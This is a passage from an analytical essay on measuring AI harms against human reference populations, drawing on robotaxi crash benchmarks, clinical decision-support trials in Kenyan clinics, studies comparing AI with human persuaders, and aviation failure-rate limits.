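The largest chatbots have enough users for a study of this size. OpenAI says that more than a billion people use ChatGPT, so two groups of 2.4 million would be about half of one percent of its users. The company could, for example, introduce a new safeguard for one group, chosen at random, and compare the two groups a year later. However, it would also need to know which users had been harmed, and it can seldom find that out.

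### Trials that nobody can run

Researchers can't randomly assign people to something they expect to hurt them. Luettgau and colleagues wanted to know whether people follow advice less readily when more is at stake, but didn't vary the stakes because that would be "ethically very challenging". They also had software check each of the chatbot's replies and replace any that looked harmful before the participant saw it. Without this filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. Filtering was the right way to treat volunteers, but it means the trial measured the effects of advice with the worst replies removed. Each participant also had only one short conversation, while the most worrying reports concern people in crisis who talk to a chatbot for weeks.

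Researchers can't ethically give people a suspected poison, but they can usually ask volunteers to stop using something, as in the ChatGPT experiment. They can also test a safeguard that might not work or might itself do harm, such as a crisis message that frightens people away from talking. Once there is good evidence that a safeguard protects people, though, withholding it from a control group becomes hard to defend.

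Effects on a whole society are a more serious obstacle, because there may be no unaffected people left to compare against. A jobseeker who never uses a chatbot can still lose an interview because employers use one to sort applications. The ChatGPT experiment has a mild version of this weakness. Someone who gives up ChatGPT may phone friends instead, but if half of those friends now prefer to talk to ChatGPT, part of its effect on loneliness still reaches that person. The experiment measures what happens when one person stops, which could be quite different from what would happen if everyone did.

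Researchers could randomise whole towns or schools instead of individuals, which captures effects that spread within each one. This takes far more people, since thirty schools are only thirty units to compare. It also fails for effects that cross town boundaries, such as those on news, elections and wages. Comparing a country with itself ten years earlier mixes the effect of AI with everything else that changed.

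Self-driving cars have society-wide effects too, such as the extra traffic from empty robotaxis. The human benchmark can't show these effects, because the human drivers share the same roads. Robotaxis are now a small part of traffic, so the distortion is probably small.

A longer causal chain therefore doesn't make harms unmeasurable in itself. It makes trials larger and slower, but with a comparison group researchers can measure harms that appear two years later or pass through several people's decisions. They need that comparison even when the chain is short. If driverless cars had replaced every human driver and nobody had kept the old crash records, investigators could describe each crash in detail and still not know whether the roads had become safer.

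## Is there a human population to compare AI systems with?

Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers without running a trial, because people were already driving the same streets and officials were already counting their crashes. Most American adults drive, so there are many crashes to count. Police record how serious the injuries were, and states estimate total miles driven, largely by counting vehicles at sample points on their roads. Police, insurers and road planners built up these records for their own purposes long before anyone needed a benchmark for robotaxis. Waymo says such reporting makes its comparison possible.

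A robotaxi mile also largely replaces a mile that a person would have driven. Waymo describes its service as comparable to human ride-hailing, so most of its passengers would probably have taken an Uber or driven themselves. Some would have caught a train or stayed at home, but researchers know roughly what a robotaxi replaces, whereas they don't know what many uses of a chatbot replace.

### Which human drivers?

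Even for cars, the choice of reference population changes what "safer than humans" means. Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives in its service areas, including people who are drunk or reading their phones. The company says this shows how its cars change the status quo, and researchers ask the same question first about new safety technology such as automatic emergency braking. It is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to welcome robotaxis, provided the robotaxis replace a typical mix of drivers.

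A passenger choosing between a Waymo and an Uber needs a comparison with ride-hailing drivers. These drivers may be safer than average because they drive for a living, or more dangerous because they work long hours and watch their phones for the next fare. Waymo says nobody has published crash and mileage data for taxi or ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of outcomes. Crash reports for Uber drivers in San Francisco are a partial exception, and Waymo's rate of crashes with any damage was only 9% lower than theirs.

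Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver calls for a comparison with people who are sober and paying attention. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for them, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. A rough calculation shows how much the missing number could matter. If impaired drivers cover a share m of all miles and account for a share c of crashed vehicles, then

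rate for everyone else = overall rate × (1 − c) / (1 − m)

If impaired drivers covered 2% of miles and accounted for 20% of the vehicles in injury crashes, excluding them would lower the human benchmark from 3.77 to 3.08 injury crashes per million miles and shrink Waymo's advantage from 82% to 78%. Distracted driving is much more common than drunk driving, so excluding it too could have a larger effect. But even if impaired and distracted driving together made up 30% of miles and 70% of crashed vehicles, the benchmark without them would be 1.62, and Waymo's rate would still be 59% lower. These shares are invented, so they only illustrate how extreme the real ones would have to be to erase the advantage.

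Waymo does use an attentive driver as a benchmark when it tests how well its software avoids collisions. It calls this driver NIEON, short for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". Such a test can start when a collision is already threatening, for example because another car has run a red light, so it doesn't depend on how many miles anyone has driven. But it also doesn't measure how often each driver gets into these situations, and avoiding them is a large part of driving well.

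| Human drivers in the comparison | What it would show | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| All local drivers | How robotaxis change today's traffic safety | None for crashes that police record |
| Ride-hailing drivers | Whether a passenger is safer in a robotaxi than in an Uber | Little public data on crashes or miles |
| Drivers of new cars | How much of the advantage comes from the vehicle | Depends on insurance claims |
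| Attentive, unimpaired drivers | Whether the software matches a person at their best | Nobody records miles driven in that state |

### Work that people already do

Care in a clinic has a reference population for much the same reason as driving does. The patients would have come anyway, and somebody would have treated them. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, a tool used at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. OpenAI funded the study, employs several of the researchers and makes GPT-4o, the model the tool uses. Penda's clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns.

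AI Consult runs in the background of the electronic patient record. When a clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the notes so far to the model, which returns a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns. Clinicians can choose whether to open a yellow warning and must acknowledge a red one before continuing, but they still make every decision.

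Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. Between January and April 2025, 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it handled nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 doctors then read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which group each came from, and marked clinically significant errors.

After a settling-in month, the clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. But the human baseline was poor. The study's figures imply that the panel found a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and a treatment error in about 57% without it and 49% with it. The tool would therefore be approved if it only had to improve on existing care, but might not be if the assisted care had to be good.

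The doctors' scoring was also much less reliable than a crash count. When two of them read the same notes, they agreed about whether there was an error only modestly more often than chance would produce (a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Because the doctors didn't know which group they were reading, such disagreement would usually make a difference between the groups harder to detect, not create one. A bigger concern is that they saw only the notes. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, partly because it flagged missing details, so some of the improvement may reflect better documentation rather than better care.

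Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits. Among those who answered, 3.8% of the patients whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Chance could easily produce that gap, and only about 39% of patients answered. Patients' own reports are also an imperfect measure of care. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), presumably because they went home with the drugs they wanted.

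The tool also ran silently during the comparison group's visits, so the researchers could see what it would have advised. A young adult with chest pain died after one of these visits, and the tool had raised several red alerts that the clinician never saw. In the group with the tool, an infant died after the tool had recommended oxygen, and nobody knows whether the clinician noticed. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm.

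Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial at the same chain, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). It used a stricter outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician didn't. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher.

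The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably in part because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the tool group and 401 to the comparison group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 90 and 585. If some clinics see sicker patients than others, the raw comparison partly reflects differences between the clinics' patients.

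Experts in the trial again judged that clinicians with the tool wrote better notes, diagnoses and plans. An effect on patients is still unproven, and Agweyu and colleagues think any benefit is probably modest. They report an estimate that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. They also say it is an open question which outcome to use for a general-purpose technology in a field as broad as primary care, because measures for any one disease miss most of what the tool is for. So even with a human comparison group, the breadth of the tool's uses made it hard to evaluate.

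Penda's staff are also an unusual reference population. Earlier rule-based reminders and other improvement work had raised the chain's adherence to guidelines from the national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year. An ordinary Kenyan clinic might gain more from AI Consult because it has more errors to prevent, or less because it lacks Penda's computers and training.

### Better than which persuaders?

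Nobody records how often people change each other's minds, so researchers comparing AI with human persuaders have to recruit the humans themselves. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that did this, with 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with either an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

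| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

*Shifts are relative to the control group. The last row includes only the 43 of 56 debaters who returned for a later experiment.*

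The AI systems' lead halves between the top and bottom rows, although they performed about equally well in every row. The coached debaters had practised against the AI that beat them and studied what it would have said in their place. Their lead over ordinary people shows why the phrase "human level" can mislead, since the range among humans (4.7 to 9.7) is wider than the gap between the best humans and the AI.

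Hackenburg and colleagues also limited the AI to messages about as short and slow as the debaters' own, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This suggests that the AI wins because it delivers far more factual claims in each conversation. The result is of little use for predicting the effects of real use, because a campaign that pays for such a system has no reason to slow it down.

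The comparison also depends on when the effect is measured. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5.

A more basic difference from driving is that fewer crashes are always better, whereas persuading more people is good or bad depending on what they come to believe. In the fourth experiment, the AI increased donations to Save the Children over the control group by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did, which most people would welcome. The same skill could sell a fraudulent investment. Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and that both kinds were about equally associated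 with persuasion. They argue that the benefit to public knowledge depends on what people would have heard otherwise. Much existing political advocacy is selective or misleading, so an AI that makes some false claims might still be better.

These figures compare individual conversations, so they are a fair guide to what changes if a campaign replaces its canvassers with AI. But software can hold far more conversations at once than the median canvasser had held in a whole career, which was about 10,000. If a campaign uses AI to add a million conversations that it could never have staffed, most of the effect comes from the extra conversations, and there is no human persuader to compare them with.

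### Activities with no earlier equivalent

People ask chatbots many questions they would never have taken to a doctor. For these, the alternative may be a search engine, an older chatbot, a nurse on the phone or nothing at all. The invented figures below show how much the comparison depends on which alternative an evaluator picks. Suppose the chatbot's answers to a certain kind of medical question lead to 10 harms per million people who ask.

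| What the person would have done instead | Harms per million | How the chatbot compares |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | Two-thirds fewer harms |
| Used a search engine | 15 | One-third fewer |
| Asked the previous model | 12 | One-sixth fewer |
| Phoned a nurse | 5 | Twice as many |

If half the users would have done nothing, 40% would have searched and 10% would have phoned a nurse, then the right benchmark is a weighted average:

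0.5 × 30 + 0.4 × 15 + 0.1 × 5 = 21.5 harms per million

The chatbot therefore cuts harm by more than half. But if a health service closes its nurse line and sends the callers to the chatbot, the benchmark is 5 and the chatbot doubles the harm with the same answers.

The result also depends on who the new users are. The figure of 30 applies if some people who do nothing are ignoring a serious symptom. If they are mostly healthy and curious, doing nothing might lead to only 2 harms per million. The benchmark would then be 7.5, and the chatbot would increase harm by a third. Researchers can estimate what users would have done by surveying them or randomising access, but nobody routinely collects this information the way states collect mileage.

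Developers most often compare a model with its predecessor, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT's replies about suicide and self-harm. They already have the data and both models receive the same requests, so the comparison is good evidence of progress. It can't show whether either model is safe, or whether people would be better off with neither. A robotaxi company that compared its cars only with last year's could improve steadily while its cars still crashed more often than human drivers.

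A companion chatbot, which people use for friendship or romance, has no close human equivalent. Its users might otherwise have phoned a friend, seen a therapist, watched television or gone to bed, and how harmful it seems would depend on which of these it was compared with. Nobody has a rate of harm per hour spent with friends to compare with the chatbot's rate per hour of conversation.

Evaluators can partly avoid this difficulty by measuring harm per person instead of per conversation. People who don't use companion chatbots also have some yearly rate of self-harm and hospital admission, so they can serve as the reference population even though they aren't doing the same activity. The two groups still have to be similar, and the method works only for harms that occur at a measurable rate without the product. It would not help with a harm that only the product can cause, such as grief when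 a company alters or withdraws a companion.

### Limits set in advance

Aviation seems to show that judging safety doesn't require a reference population. An airliner's hydraulic system has no human counterpart, but regulators can still decide whether it is safe enough because they limit how often it may fail dangerously.

According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the usual limit is that all the systems on an aircraft together should cause less than one accident in 10 million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Assuming a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each failure may happen at most once in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

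No manufacturer can test for a rate that low, since the rule of three would require 3 billion flight hours without a failure. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of parts. If a function is lost only when two independent units both fail, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance of both failing in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰. This calculation depends on the units failing independently, so the rules don't rely on it alone. In *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), guidance it has since replaced, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told engineers to assume that any single part would fail on any flight, however unlikely that was. The aircraft still had to be able to fly and land safely.

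These limits are less absolute than they look, because the 10⁻⁷ limit takes earlier aircraft as its reference population. According to the aviation training firm Sassofia (2024), serious accidents from operational and airframe-related causes historically happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems accounted for about a tenth of them. Regulators set the limit at that rate so that new designs would do no worse.

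The European Union took the same approach in its rules for approving driverless vehicles. It suggested a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on accident data for existing buses, coaches, lorries and cars. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is one death per 250 million miles, a little over a third of the American death rate in 2013. Showing that a vehicle meets this limit through driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport, which is again a comparison with human driving.

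Writing the number down helps because a fixed limit can still be used after the population it came from is gone. But someone has to measure that population while it still exists, and nobody did so for most of the things people now ask chatbots to do.

Aviation's method of showing that a design meets a limit would also be hard to copy. A language model has no list of parts with known failure rates, and a second copy of the same model is a poor backup because it will probably make the same mistakes. The FAA has faced a similar difficulty with escape slides and emergency lighting. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) exempts certain failures of this equipment from the agency's probability requirements, because so many different things can lead to an evacuation that nobody can calculate the probability of one. The FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. A regulator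 could treat chatbots the same way by requiring, for example, that they give crisis-line details when a user mentions suicide, even if nobody knows how many lives this saves.

Someone would still have to choose the limit for a chatbot. Developers could set their own, but they profit from a lax one. The FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft, and medical and financial regulators have comparable powers over some products. Medical and financial regulators could reasonably set limits for a diagnostic tool or a lending assistant, based on the record of the doctors and lenders who already do that work. No regulator has a similar record for everything a general assistant does.

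Even the unit would be contentious. Applying aviation's figure of one in a billion to messages would permit about 900 serious harms a year at ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of about 2.5 billion messages a day. Whether that is tolerable depends largely on what would have happened to the same people without ChatGPT, which a limit alone doesn't measure.

The exception is catastrophic misuse, such as help with a biological weapon. Helping terrorists no more often than human experts do would not make a chatbot acceptable, so the limit on that risk has to be absolute.
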